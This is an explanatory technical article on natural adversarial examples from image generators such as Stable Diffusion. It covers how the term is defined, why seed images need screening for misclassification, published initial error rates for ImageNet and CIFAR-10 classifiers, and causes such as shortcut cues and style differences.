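# Natural adversarial examples from generative models: why they arise and how to screen seed images for them

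## What a natural adversarial example is

An image classifier takes a picture and returns the name of a class. An adversarial example is a picture that it misclassifies. The term usually refers to a picture that somebody has altered to cause the error, often by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A natural adversarial example is a realistic picture that the classifier gets wrong without any such alteration. Some are photographs, and others come from image generators, which are models that produce a new picture from random numbers and a description.

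Suppose a researcher gives a generator the text "An image of a broccoli" and gets back a picture that anyone would recognise as broccoli. A classifier that has learned the class from thousands of labelled photographs nevertheless labels it "cauliflower". Nobody searched for a picture that would be misclassified; this one came from the random numbers the generator happened to draw. In *SD-NAE*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image generator, to make pictures of ten classes, including broccoli, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to classify them. They wanted to fool the network on purpose, so they kept only starting pictures that it classified correctly, since a misclassified one might already be a natural adversarial example.

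The case involves three labels that are easy to confuse. The prompt label, y, is the class the researcher asked for. The true label, O(x), is the class careful human viewers see in the image x. The prediction, F(x), is the class returned by the target classifier F, the model whose errors are under study. For the broccoli above, O(x) = y and F(x) ≠ O(x).

### Classifiers and generators

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its most common version has 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on it scores each class, and the class with the highest score is its top-1 prediction. An ordinary classifier of this kind has no output for "none of these", so F(x) is defined for every image, even static. O(x) is defined only when people can recognise a class in the image.

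A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other, and "adversarial" in the name refers only to this training. The generator turns a vector of random numbers z, the latent noise, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. After training, the generator is a fixed function x = g(z), or x = g(z, y) if it also takes a class label y. Drawing a new z with the same y gives a new image of the same class.

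A diffusion model is trained by gradually adding random noise to real images until nothing of them remains, while a network learns to estimate the noise in partly noised images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise z and removes some of the estimated noise at each of many steps. Lin and colleagues write the whole procedure as x = G(z; e), where e is a numerical encoding of the prompt. Like the GAN, it takes latent noise and a condition as input and outputs an image.

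Two settings of the sampler matter for what follows, and the first is the guidance scale. At each step t the network estimates the noise in the current image x_t twice, once with the prompt c and once without it, and the sampler combines the estimates. In the notation of Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, slightly shortened, the combination is

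ε̃ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

where ∅ stands for the empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. With w = 0 the prompt has no influence, with w = 1 the sampler follows the prompted estimate, and with larger values it goes past that estimate in the same direction. Lin and colleagues kept the default of 7.5. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, explain the effect in terms of probability: guidance raises p(y | x_t), the probability of the class given the image, to the power w, so a scale above 1 concentrates the output on images that most clearly belong to the class. They add that the result is no longer the distribution which the diffusion process itself would give for that class, although the pictures often look better. A hundred broccoli images generated at a scale of 7.5 are therefore not a fair sample of how broccoli looks in photographs.

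The other setting is whether the sampler adds fresh randomness on the way. The DDIM sampler, which Lin and colleagues ran for 20 steps, adds none in its deterministic form. From the noise estimate it computes a guess x̂₀ at the finished image, then moves to the next, less noisy level:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̃

Here ᾱ is a fixed schedule that rises towards 1 as noise is removed. The right-hand side contains no random term, so z, the prompt, the guidance scale and the number of steps together determine the image. A researcher can generate an image, check how the classifier labels it, and later start an attack from the same image. With a sampler that adds new noise at every step, the same z gives a different image each time unless the researcher also records and reuses that noise.

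### Definitions with and without a starting image

Research on adversarial examples began with small changes to existing pictures. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, objected that an attacker need not stay near any existing picture. Somebody who wants to fool a car's sign detector could manufacture a new stop sign in another font and size, and it would serve as long as people still read it as a stop sign. To make the difference exact they gave two definitions. Let S be the set of images that look realistic to people, T a set of labelled test images within S, and ε a small number that limits how far an image may move under some measure of distance. In the notation used above:

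- Perturbation-based adversarial examples are the images x in S for which some x′ in T satisfies ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and F(x′) = O(x′) = O(x) ≠ F(x).
- Unrestricted adversarial examples are the images x in S for which O(x) ≠ F(x).

The perturbation-based definition requires that the classifier is right about the starting image x′, that the change from x′ to x preserves the true label, and that the classifier is wrong about x. The unrestricted definition keeps only the third condition. Song and colleagues point out that every perturbation-based example is therefore also an unrestricted one, and they present their unrestricted definition as a strict generalisation.

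However, the nearby test image x′ served two purposes, and both are lost when it is removed. One was to supply the true label, since an image x almost identical to a labelled x′ could take the same label. Song and colleagues used human judgement instead. They showed each generated image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform, and took the majority answer as the true label. Workers could click "N/A" if an image showed nothing legitimate. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority answer matched the known label 99.6% of the time.

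The perturbation-based definition also required the target classifier F to label the starting image correctly, but the unrestricted definition does not. An attack on a generated image begins from a seed image, which is the image before any adversarial optimisation. If F already misclassifies the seed image, it satisfies O(x) ≠ F(x) before the attack begins. A researcher who then runs the attack and tests only its final output will record a success that the attack did not cause. The remedy is screening, which means attacking only the seed images that F labels correctly. With unrestricted examples, screening is a separate step that an experiment can omit without contradicting the definition.

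A later paper, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), restores to the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example the requirement that the model classify the original image correctly. Without it, an adversary could leave a misclassified image unchanged and falsely claim success. For simplicity, the definition excludes images generated from scratch, because two of its conditions compare the result with a reference image. This exclusion seems broader than necessary for attacks that start from a generated image, since the seed image can serve as the reference and *SCOOTER* allows original images to be synthetic. If the seed is treated as the original, the requirement that the model classify it correctly is the screening rule.

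The meaning of "unrestricted" has since drifted. Chen and colleagues describe unrestricted examples as ones that drop the distance limit but stay natural and preserve the semantics of the image, and most of the attacks they compare alter an existing photograph. They note that NatADiff is an exception because its outputs have no clean reference. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) instead admits any image with a recognisable class, realistic or not. An author who writes "unrestricted" may therefore mean an edited photograph or an image generated from scratch, and only the edited photograph has a labelled original to check against.

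Human judgement also matters because real generators do not always produce what the prompt names. Song and colleagues note that with an ideal generator, one could find every unrestricted example by looking for pairs of z and y with F(g(z, y)) ≠ y. This test uses the prompt label in place of the true label. Suppose the prompt reads "broccoli" but the picture shows a cauliflower. If F returns "cauliflower", the test reports an error where the classifier made none, and if F returns "broccoli", the test misses a real error. Lin and colleagues found that 8 of their 100 initial broccoli images looked weird or unnatural, which puts their membership of S in doubt whatever F returned. Dunn and colleagues took an ordinary GAN for handwritten digits, one not tuned to fool any classifier, and collected the images on which the classifier disagreed with the requested digit. Human judges saw the requested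 digit in only 66% of them. About a third of the apparent errors might therefore not have been errors, though this figure comes from one small generator and is weak evidence about current ones.

### What "natural" means

"Natural" has had at least two meanings in this literature, and the older one includes generated images. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, applied the word to pictures and sentences produced by a GAN. They objected that a classifier in use is unlikely to encounter pixel perturbations, so they searched among latent vectors instead. They started from the encoding of a given image and looked for the closest vector that generated a picture with a different prediction. For a handwritten 5, the result was a 5 with slightly different strokes. "Natural" here means that the picture looks like one the data could plausibly contain. The survey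 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains the word in the same way, as lying within the manifold of natural inputs.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used "natural" in a stricter sense. Their "real-world, unmodified, and naturally occurring" examples are photographs from public websites, which they filtered for classifier errors to build the ImageNet-A test set. They wrote that their procedure resembles that of Song and colleagues, except that they sample from the real world instead of a generative model. On this reading, a generated image of broccoli cannot be a natural adversarial example, however convincing it looks.

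Researchers who work with diffusion models mostly state the strict definition but apply the loose one. Lin and colleagues define their set S as the images that "naturally arise in the real world" and look realistic to people. Taken literally, this excludes every image they generate. In practice, they rely on the requirement that images look realistic and assume that Stable Diffusion approximates natural-looking images. Collins and colleagues similarly define natural adversarial samples as natural images that the classifier gets wrong, and call them perturbation-free and naturally occurring, but then offer a method to generate them. They do measure how closely their outputs resemble known errors on photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of images lie in a neural network's feature space.

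A misclassified photograph shows that a camera can produce an input on which the classifier fails, whereas a generated image may contain something that photographs lack, so its misclassification shows only that this generator can produce such an input. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the concern that synthesised images in general may not reliably indicate real-world robustness. Lin and colleagues object that filtering photographs gives less control, because people have to take whatever errors turn up, while a generator can supply images of a chosen class on demand.

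The strict sense is safer for claims about how often a deployed classifier will fail on its users' pictures, because generated images would need a further argument to count as evidence. But it is useless for studying generators, since it excludes the images they produce. That work needs the wider sense, in which a natural adversarial example is a realistic image, photographed or generated, that has no perturbation added to its pixels and that the classifier misclassifies.

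The distinction between generating an adversarial image and perturbing an existing one is not always clear. Collins and colleagues observe that when an attack feeds the classifier's gradient directly into the diffusion process, the image is often almost identical to the one the model would have made without it. The difference then amounts to a small pixel perturbation, even though nobody added one to a finished image. This problem does not arise with an unaltered seed image.

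### Whether natural examples are a special case of perturbed ones

Collins and colleagues state that natural adversarial samples are a subset of constrained ones, which are a subset of unconstrained ones. This follows from their definitions, although it sounds odd to count unmodified photographs among the products of pixel attacks. They define a constrained sample as any image x + δ where x is a natural image, δ is no larger than ε, and F(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ). A natural image x that the classifier F gets wrong meets this definition with δ = 0, because a zero perturbation is within the limit.

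The same argument fails under Song and colleagues' perturbation-based definition. With δ = 0, the starting image and the result are the same image, so F would have to classify it both correctly and incorrectly. A misclassified image could still qualify if a correctly classified test image with the same true label lay within ε of it, but this would be very unlikely for a newly generated image. If any natural image could serve as the starting image, some misclassified images near the decision boundary would qualify, but there is no reason to expect that all of them would, as the subset claim requires. The inclusion therefore depends on allowing both a zero perturbation and a misclassified starting image. The other half of the claim, that natural adversarial examples are unrestricted adversarial examples, holds under either definition.

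Four small cases illustrate the differences. Each starts with a natural image of broccoli. The true label stays "broccoli", any change to the image is below ε, and no other test image lies nearby.

| Prediction at the start | Change to the image | Prediction at the end | Perturbation-based | Constrained | Unrestricted | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| broccoli | small | cauliflower | yes | yes | yes | yes |
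| cauliflower | none | cauliflower | no | yes | yes | no |
| cauliflower | small | cucumber | no | yes | yes | yes |
| cauliflower | small | broccoli | no | no | no | yes |

The last column is the criterion of Zhao and colleagues, which requires only that the prediction differ from the one on the starting image. It gives the strangest result of the four definitions because it counts a corrected mistake as an adversarial example. In their experiment with photographs of churches and towers, the classifier had a test accuracy of 71.3%. It misclassified the other 28.7%, and with only two classes, any changed prediction on those images is correct, provided the picture still shows the same kind of building.

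Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted definitions of adversarial examples by what they compare the final prediction with: the prediction on the original input, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the perturbed input. They recommend the true label of the perturbed input, because only that comparison guarantees an actual error. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that this is hard to apply in practice because perturbed images usually have no label of their own, and adds that authors often leave their choice of definition implicit. According to Diochnos and colleagues, a changed prediction and an actual error coincide when the classifier is right about the original input and the perturbation does not change the true label. Neither condition is guaranteed for generated images. Screening ensures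 that the classifier is right about the seed image, and human viewers have to confirm the true labels of both the seed and the generated image.

### A test error under another name

A natural adversarial example is a test error. Collins and colleagues note that these samples are "more commonly known as test-time errors". When Diochnos and colleagues set the permitted perturbation to zero, their measure of adversarial risk becomes the ordinary error rate. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) consider the case where the classifier disagrees with the human label before any perturbation. They call this a "standard classification error rather than adversarial error" and exclude it from their definition.

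*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the definition that an adversarial example is an input which an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The input must come from an adversary, but it needs no special properties. The broccoli image at the beginning of this section would not count, because nobody designed it to cause a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an attacker who is free to choose the input has no need to design one, and can pick a picture that the classifier already gets wrong.

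The term "natural adversarial example" differs from "test error" mainly in implying that someone selects the image. An error rate measures how often a classifier fails on images that arrive at random, and a classifier with a low rate may be good enough for that setting. A low rate offers little protection against a person who can generate a thousand pictures of broccoli, try them all and submit the one that the classifier gets wrong. Careful viewers must also agree on the image's class, and the classifier must return a different one. This excludes test errors caused by wrong labels in the dataset or by pictures that people cannot agree on.

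Whether seed images need screening depends on what the researcher wants to know. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must work from a given image from attackers who may submit anything that meets some requirement, such as being a picture of a cat. For the second kind, a seed image that is misclassified from the start is a success, and it takes less effort than most. A researcher who asks whether such an attacker could get the classifier to misclassify a picture of broccoli should therefore count it. But to measure what an optimisation method achieves, the researcher must exclude the image, because the method did nothing to it. Lin and colleagues start from correctly classified images for this reason, so that they can attribute the errors to their optimisation and not to the generator.

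## How often classifiers get freshly generated images wrong

The initial error rate is the share of unscreened seed images for which the prediction F(x) differs from the prompt label y. It is easy to compute because nobody has to inspect the images. But it ignores the true label O(x), so it counts the generator's failures together with the classifier's errors.

### Four possible outcomes

The true label either matches the prompt label or does not, and the same goes for the prediction. For a prompt that asks for broccoli, the combinations are:

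| True label | Prediction | What the image is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| O = y | F = y | a sound seed | broccoli, labelled "broccoli" |
| O = y | F ≠ y | a natural adversarial example | broccoli, labelled "cauliflower" |
| O ≠ y | F ≠ y | usually a generator failure | a cauliflower, labelled "cauliflower" |
| O ≠ y | F = y | a wrong image that passes unnoticed | a cauliflower, labelled "broccoli" |

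Comparing F with y gives the same result for the misread broccoli and the correctly read cauliflower. The classifier's confidence does not help much, since a network can give "cauliflower" a high score in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at the picture, or at least use a second source of evidence about what it shows.

The word "usually" is in the table because an image that misses the prompt may show another class, which the classifier may or may not recognise, or nothing that people can name. If such an image clearly shows a cauliflower and the classifier returns "cucumber", the classifier has also made a mistake. Lin and colleagues point out that the image is still a valid natural adversarial example, because the definition requires only O(x) ≠ F(x). In their own experiment, however, they counted an image only if it showed the class they had asked for.

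### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher prompts a model for 1,000 images of one class, and careful viewers find that 80 do not show it. The classifier gives the prompt label to 810 of the 920 images that do show the class and to 10 of the 80 that do not.

| | F = y | F ≠ y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| O = y | 810 | 110 | 920 |
| O ≠ y | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

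The initial error rate is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. Only 110 of those 180 images, assuming they look realistic, are natural adversarial examples for the prompted class. They make up 11% of the batch and 12% of the images that show the class. A researcher who published all 180 as natural adversarial examples would be wrong about 70 of them, or 39%. The other 820 images, if kept as seeds, would include 10 that don't show the class.

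The arithmetic holds for any batch. Let q be the share of images that miss the prompted class, a the classifier's error rate on images that show it, and b the share of the misses to which the classifier gives the prompt label anyway. Then the initial error rate e is

e = (1 − q) · a + q · (1 − b)

which in the example is 0.11 + 0.07. The same 18% could come from a flawless generator and a classifier that is wrong on 18% of the pictures, or from a generator that misses the class 18% of the time and a classifier that names every picture correctly. Nothing in e distinguishes the two.

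Knowing q narrows the range. The share of natural adversarial examples for the prompted class equals e − q(1 − b), and since b lies between 0 and 1, that share lies between e − q and e. In the example it must be between 10% and 18%, even if the researcher doesn't know how the classifier labels the 80 misses. People need to check only the 180 disagreements to find the exact value, although this would not find the 10 wrong pictures among the agreements.

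### ImageNet classifiers on Stable Diffusion images

Before choosing classes to attack, Lin and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 random ImageNet classes and ran them through a ResNet-50. Only 25 classes reached 90% accuracy, measured as agreement with the prompt. In each of the other 75, at least 11 of the 100 predictions differed from the prompt, so the error rate over all 10,000 images was at least 8.25%. The true rate may have been much higher, because accuracy in those 75 classes could have been far below 89%. With 100 images per class, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 3 percentage points, so some classes near the threshold will have passed or missed it by chance.

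The generator was a small model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 2.1. It produced 128×128-pixel images, which the researchers enlarged to the classifier's input size of 224×224. They kept the images small so that the later optimisation would fit on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Their result is therefore good evidence about this set-up, which other researchers with one graphics card may well copy, but weaker evidence about full-size images.

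The researchers also checked the broccoli images by eye and judged 8 of the 100 initial images unnatural-looking. Broccoli was among the classes that had reached 90%, so if these were the same 100 images, the classifier disagreed with the prompt on at most 10. If it disagreed on 10, between 2 and 10 of those were natural adversarial examples, depending on how many of the 8 odd-looking images were among them. An odd-looking image can still be recognisable as broccoli, in which case it fails the realism requirement but meets the requirement that O = y. The check is limited because a count of 8 in 100 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 4% to 15%, and the researchers did the judging themselves. The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate for other classes.

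Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *CNS-Bench*, a benchmark of how well classifiers handle snow, fog, cartoon style and similar changes. To see how much Stable Diffusion's ordinary output differs from ImageNet, they generated images of 100 randomly selected classes, apparently 200 per class, with the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the class name. A ResNet-50 assigned the prompt label to 68% of them, so its initial error rate was 32%.

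They then changed only the prompt. Using textual inversion, they replaced the class name with a numerical encoding tuned on ImageNet's own photographs of the class, so that the generator would depict the class as ImageNet does. The same classifier now agreed with 74% of the labels, and the Fréchet inception distance between the generated images and the photographs fell from 33.8 to 27.1. Changing how the class was described to the generator thus cut the initial error rate by six points. Because an initial error rate depends on the generator, prompt and classifier together, it is a mistake to quote it as a property of the classifier alone.

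The 32% and 26% error rates should be compared with how often classifiers get ordinary photographs wrong. The ResNet-50 that Dünkel and colleagues used as the starting point of a later experiment misclassified about 20% of ImageNet validation photographs (its accuracy was 80.15%). The gap of roughly 12 points between that and the 32% is approximate, because the 20% covers the whole validation set and the generated images cover only 100 classes. Still, it suggests that a large part of the 32% is the error expected from this kind of network on any new pictures with ImageNet labels.

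### After the off-class pictures are removed

Dünkel and colleagues filtered their benchmark to keep only images that still showed the intended class. They report that accuracy was significantly lower on the unfiltered images because the generator's failures counted as classifier errors. Their automatic filter measured how well each image matched a text description of its class and how closely the altered versions resembled the unaltered one, and it used no model trained on ImageNet. After filtering, a ResNet-50 reached 91% accuracy on images without added snow or cartoon style. Across the more than 40 classifiers tested, accuracy on these images ranged from 81% for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to 94% for the largest versions of ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network.

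The fall in ResNet-50's error rate from 26% to 9% does not measure how many images failed to show their class, for at least two reasons. The 26% came from 100 randomly chosen classes, whereas the benchmark uses a fixed list with many distinctive animals and objects, such as the giant panda and the school bus. The filter also removed good images. In a test on hand-labelled images, it discarded 88% of those that did not show the class and 12% of those that did.

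The size of the benchmark suggests an even stronger selection. With 100 classes, 14 kinds of change, 50 random seeds and 6 levels of severity, the researchers would have generated 420,000 images, but the published set has 192,168. It has exactly 32,028 at each level, which suggests that they dropped a picture at all six levels if any version failed. In that case, an unaltered picture stayed in only if its class was still recognizable after a change such as heavy snow or conversion to cartoon style. Such pictures are probably easier to classify than average, and a ResNet-50 does better on them than on photographs.

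However, the filtered set gives a better estimate of true classifier errors than any unfiltered rate, because it has had a human check. In a user study, Dünkel and colleagues found that about 1% of the benchmark's images did not show their class. With e = 9% and q = 1%, between 8% and 9% of the images show the prompted class and are misclassified by the ResNet-50. For the best classifiers, with e = 6%, the range is 5% to 6%. The 1% applies to the whole benchmark, and the unaltered pictures probably include fewer images that don't show their class, which would move the estimates towards the upper ends of these ranges. So even among pictures that favour the classifier, about one in twelve is a natural adversarial example for a standard ResNet-50, provided it also looks realistic.

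### Much higher and much lower rates

Some published rates fall above this range and others below it. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) tested VGG16, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on 37,359 synthetic pictures of cats and dogs. The test was lenient, counting a prediction as right if a correct class was among the three with the highest scores. VGG16 was right on about 14.7% of the synthetic pictures and 83.4% of real ones. MobileNetV3-small, a compact network for phones, was right on 15.3% and 88.3%.

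The classifiers are probably not the cause of an initial error rate of 85% on such familiar animals, since they classified the photographs well. ImageNet has no plain "cat" or "dog" class, only narrower classes such as breeds, but any scoring problem this caused would have affected the photographs too. The researchers conclude that there is a significant gap between their real and synthetic images. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of the misclassified images were recognisable cats, so anyone building a collection of "natural adversarial examples" from this batch would need to inspect it unusually carefully.

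*GenSyn10* (2026) is at the other end of the range. It contains 60,000 images from three modern generators and imitates CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small (32×32-pixel) photographs in ten broad classes. The best of several classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 gave the prompt label to 96.86% of the generated images it was tested on, an initial error rate of about 3%.

Much of the difference from ImageNet is probably due to the number of classes. A classifier with ten options cannot confuse one breed of terrier with another. Dünkel and colleagues saw a similar result with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of just ten object categories. Its accuracy on Stable Diffusion images of the same categories stayed near 95%, even with moderate snow, rain or fog. In their main benchmark, they generated images of only 100 ImageNet classes but let each classifier choose among all 1,000 labels.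 Restricting the choice to those 100 could only have lowered the error rate, because every label removed would have been a wrong answer.

*GenSyn10* takes the high accuracy as confirmation that its images show the intended content. Lin and colleagues used the same kind of figure to decide which classes their classifier handled reliably. High agreement between the classifier and the prompt labels gives some support to both conclusions, because a poor generator and a poor classifier would rarely agree by accident. It cannot rule out unnoticed errors, where the image is wrong but the classifier returns the prompt label anyway.

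| Source | Generator | Classifier | Initial error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | small Stable Diffusion 2.1 variant, 128×128 enlarged to 224×224 | ResNet-50 | above 10% in 75 of 100 classes |
| Dünkel and colleagues, 2025 | Stable Diffusion 2.0, class name as prompt | ResNet-50 | 32% |
| Dünkel and colleagues, 2025 | the same, with textual inversion | ResNet-50 | 26% |
| Dünkel and colleagues, 2025 | the same, after filtering, other classes | ResNet-50 | 9% |
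| *The effects of using created synthetic images*, 2025 | synthetic cats and dogs | VGG16 | 85%, on the three best guesses |
| *GenSyn10*, 2026 | three modern generators, 32×32 | best CIFAR-10 classifier | 3% |

The 9% is not strictly an initial error rate, because the filter had already removed some of the seed images.

### Newer generators

Most of the ImageNet figures come from Stable Diffusion 2, a generation of models that later ones have overtaken in image quality. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared thirteen openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025. Their main question was whether the images make good training data. For each generator they produced 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, at 512×512 pixels in most cases, and reduced them to 256×256. They trained a fresh ResNet-50 on these images alone, then tested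 it on real photographs and on further images from the same generator. These are some of the results with plain class names as prompts:

| Training images | Released | Accuracy on new images from the same source | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 51.6% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 83.2% | 30.5% |
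| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 77.6% | 28.2% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 97.9% | 9.9% |

High accuracy on images from the same source means that pictures with the same prompt resemble one another and differ clearly from the rest, so the classes are easy to separate. Twelve of the thirteen generators score higher than real photographs. Scores have risen unevenly over time, but the newest models are near the top. Versions of a model that generate in only a few steps can score far higher than slower versions (97.6% for the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 large, against 77.6% for the slower one).

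Each classifier was trained on images from the generator it was tested on, so these percentages are not initial error rates. Suppose a generator draws a construction crane whenever the prompt is "crane", while the researcher means the bird. A classifier trained on that generator's images learns to label the machine "crane" and scores perfectly, but one trained on photographs of the bird is wrong every time when judged by the prompt label. Separability therefore cannot show whether a generator's images of a class look like ImageNet's.

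Adamkiewicz and colleagues also measured how well a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs classifies the synthetic images, which does bear on the initial error rate. They describe images from newer generators as "increasingly easy for real-trained models to classify". Other things equal, a researcher who repeated Lin and colleagues' class measurement with a 2025 generator should therefore expect fewer disagreements. Newer generators follow prompts better, which lowers q, and produce less varied pictures, which plausibly lowers a. Either change, or both, could cause the decline. Only the second change would make natural adversarial examples rarer among images that do show the class, and the accuracy of a real-trained classifier does not distinguish between them.

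The low score of Stable Diffusion 2.1 is relevant to the older measurements because Lin and colleagues used a generator descended from it and *CNS-Bench* used its immediate predecessor. A network trained on 500 of this model's images per class still misclassified almost half of the new ones. Many of the new images may have shown no clear sign of the class in the prompt. If so, a fair part of the disagreements in the two earlier experiments were generator failures. The results are only loosely comparable, however, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2.0 and the others used 7.5. A lower scale makes images follow the prompt less closely, so it probably leaves more that miss it.

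Less variety also changes how errors are distributed across classes. If a generator draws nearly the same picture of a class each time, the classifier will tend to get almost all of that class's images right or almost all of them wrong. An average error rate of 5% over 200 classes could mean that the classifier gets 5% of each class's images wrong, or that it gets every image wrong in 10 classes and none wrong in the other 190. The overall average doesn't distinguish these cases, so a count by class, like Lin and colleagues', is more informative with new generators than it was with old ones.

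The trend also applies to prompts that contain only a class name. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used captions of two or three sentences describing the objects, the setting and the background, the images covered much more of the range found in real photographs. More variety gives a classifier more opportunities to fail, so a low error rate measured with bare class names may not hold with longer prompts.

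## Why unaltered generated images fool a classifier

A seed image can end up with the wrong label because of a weakness in the classifier, a fault in the picture, or both. These causes overlap, since an odd picture is more likely than a typical one to expose a weakness. It still helps to separate them because they need different fixes. Improving the classifier won't correct a prompt that produces the wrong object, and a classifier that relies on the background will still do so if the generator improves.

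### Ordinary test error

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class, and these regions never match the human classes exactly. Some pictures that people recognise as broccoli therefore lie in the region labelled "cauliflower". A generator that starts from random latent noise will sometimes produce one of them. If each picture has probability a of falling in the wrong region, independently of the others, the chance that a batch of n pictures contains at least one such error is

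1 − (1 − a)^n

If a classifier is wrong on 1% of a class, the chance that it misclassifies at least one picture from that class is 63% for 100 pictures and over 99.99% for 1,000. These errors can occur without an attack or a defective generator.

Classifiers also mislabel some of the photographs that researchers use as starting points for attacks. Collins and colleagues ran nine classifiers on one such set and found error rates from 2.9% to 10.9%, with an average of 5.7%. ViT-H, a large network that they describe as the state of the art, had the highest rate. This odd result may reflect how the compilers chose the photographs.

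In an experiment where generated and real handwritten digits were very similar, a classifier's error rate was no higher on the generated ones. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, trained a diffusion model on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their classifier, a small convolutional network trained on the same collection, labelled 99.02% of the real test images correctly and gave the requested label to 99.5% of the generated ones. Its few errors on generated digits were unevenly spread, with 2% of the requested sevens classified as threes. For ImageNet classes, however, the error rates in the previous section were often well above those for photographs, so ordinary test error cannot fully explain them.

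### Cues that usually accompany a class

During training, a network learns to rely on any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not the feature belongs to the object. Most photographs of sharks show the sea, so open water helps to predict the label "shark". Collins and colleagues give the example of a classifier that relies on the water and misclassifies a shark lying on sand. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Surroundings are the most obvious kind, but a texture or a rough outline can also be one if it occurs mostly with one class.

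Shortcuts would also explain why one natural adversarial example often fools several classifiers. Separate photograph collections share many regularities, so networks trained on them can independently learn the same shortcuts. Collins and colleagues take this explanation from earlier research, including Hendrycks and colleagues' work on ImageNet-A.

To illustrate this, they took three ImageNet-A photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies and computed the gradient ∇ₓ log p(ỹ | x) for each, where ỹ is the wrong class. The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the wrong class changes as a pixel changes slightly. A heat map of the gradient shows where in the picture the prediction is most sensitive.

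| True label | Prediction | Where the gradient is concentrated | Suggested shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| school bus | snowplow | the bus and the snowbanks along the road | a vehicle beside snow |
| snail | cockroach | the snail and its shadow | a dark elliptical object |
| power switch | pay phone | the switch | a vertical rectangular box |

Only the bus picture clearly involves the background. In the other two, the gradient lies mostly on the object itself, which one would also expect if the classifier simply confused two similar shapes. Even for the bus, the map shows only the effect of very small changes, not whether the classifier would return "school bus" if the snow were gone. To find out, someone would have to replace the snowbanks with dry road without changing the bus, then run the classifier again. Collins and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing that the maps suggest these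 associations.

Their attack provides some indirect support. It can push a diffusion model to include features of a chosen wrong class, and stronger pushing made the images fool more classifiers that played no part in making them. ViT-H's error rate on these images rose from 32.6% with no push to 53.7% at the strongest setting. However, some images made at high settings contained both objects, or only the wrong one, which explains part of the increase more simply than shortcuts do.

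The three maps come from photographs, so applying the shortcut account to generated images requires a further inference. A generator given only a class name will probably draw the object in its usual surroundings, and a classifier that relies on those surroundings will do well. Longer prompts put objects in more varied settings, so they should cause more shortcut errors. If so, a researcher who switches from "school bus" to "a school bus on a snowy road" should expect more errors, even though the generator draws the bus equally well.

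### Differences between photographs and generated images

A classifier's accuracy on photographs reliably predicts its accuracy on other pictures only if those pictures resemble the photographs. Generated pictures can differ from them in style, composition and resolution.

Differences in style come partly from the generator's training data. Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025), in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, show ImageNet classes for which a diffusion model drew the right object in a distinctly different visual style. They call this "visual domain shift" and attribute it to a style bias in the training data. They add that developers often tune such models for creative work and measure them by human preference, which favours attractive pictures over varied ones. Giving the model a real photograph of the class along with the class name reduced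 the problem. But they wanted better images for training new classifiers, and did not measure how often an existing classifier misclassified the unusual pictures.

The textual inversion experiment by Dünkel and colleagues comes closer to such a measurement. It cut the initial error rate by six points, but a description tuned on ImageNet's photographs can also correct a misinterpreted class name, so an unknown part of the improvement may be unrelated to style.

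Generated images can match the style of the training photographs but differ in composition. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used automatic captions of ImageNet photographs as prompts in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*. One caption, for the tench, a freshwater fish, describes a man holding a fish. If many training photographs look like this, a classifier may learn to use hands and fishing clothes as a shortcut for recognizing a tench. A generator prompted with "tench" might draw the fish alone in the water, and the classifier could then misclassify it because those cues are missing.

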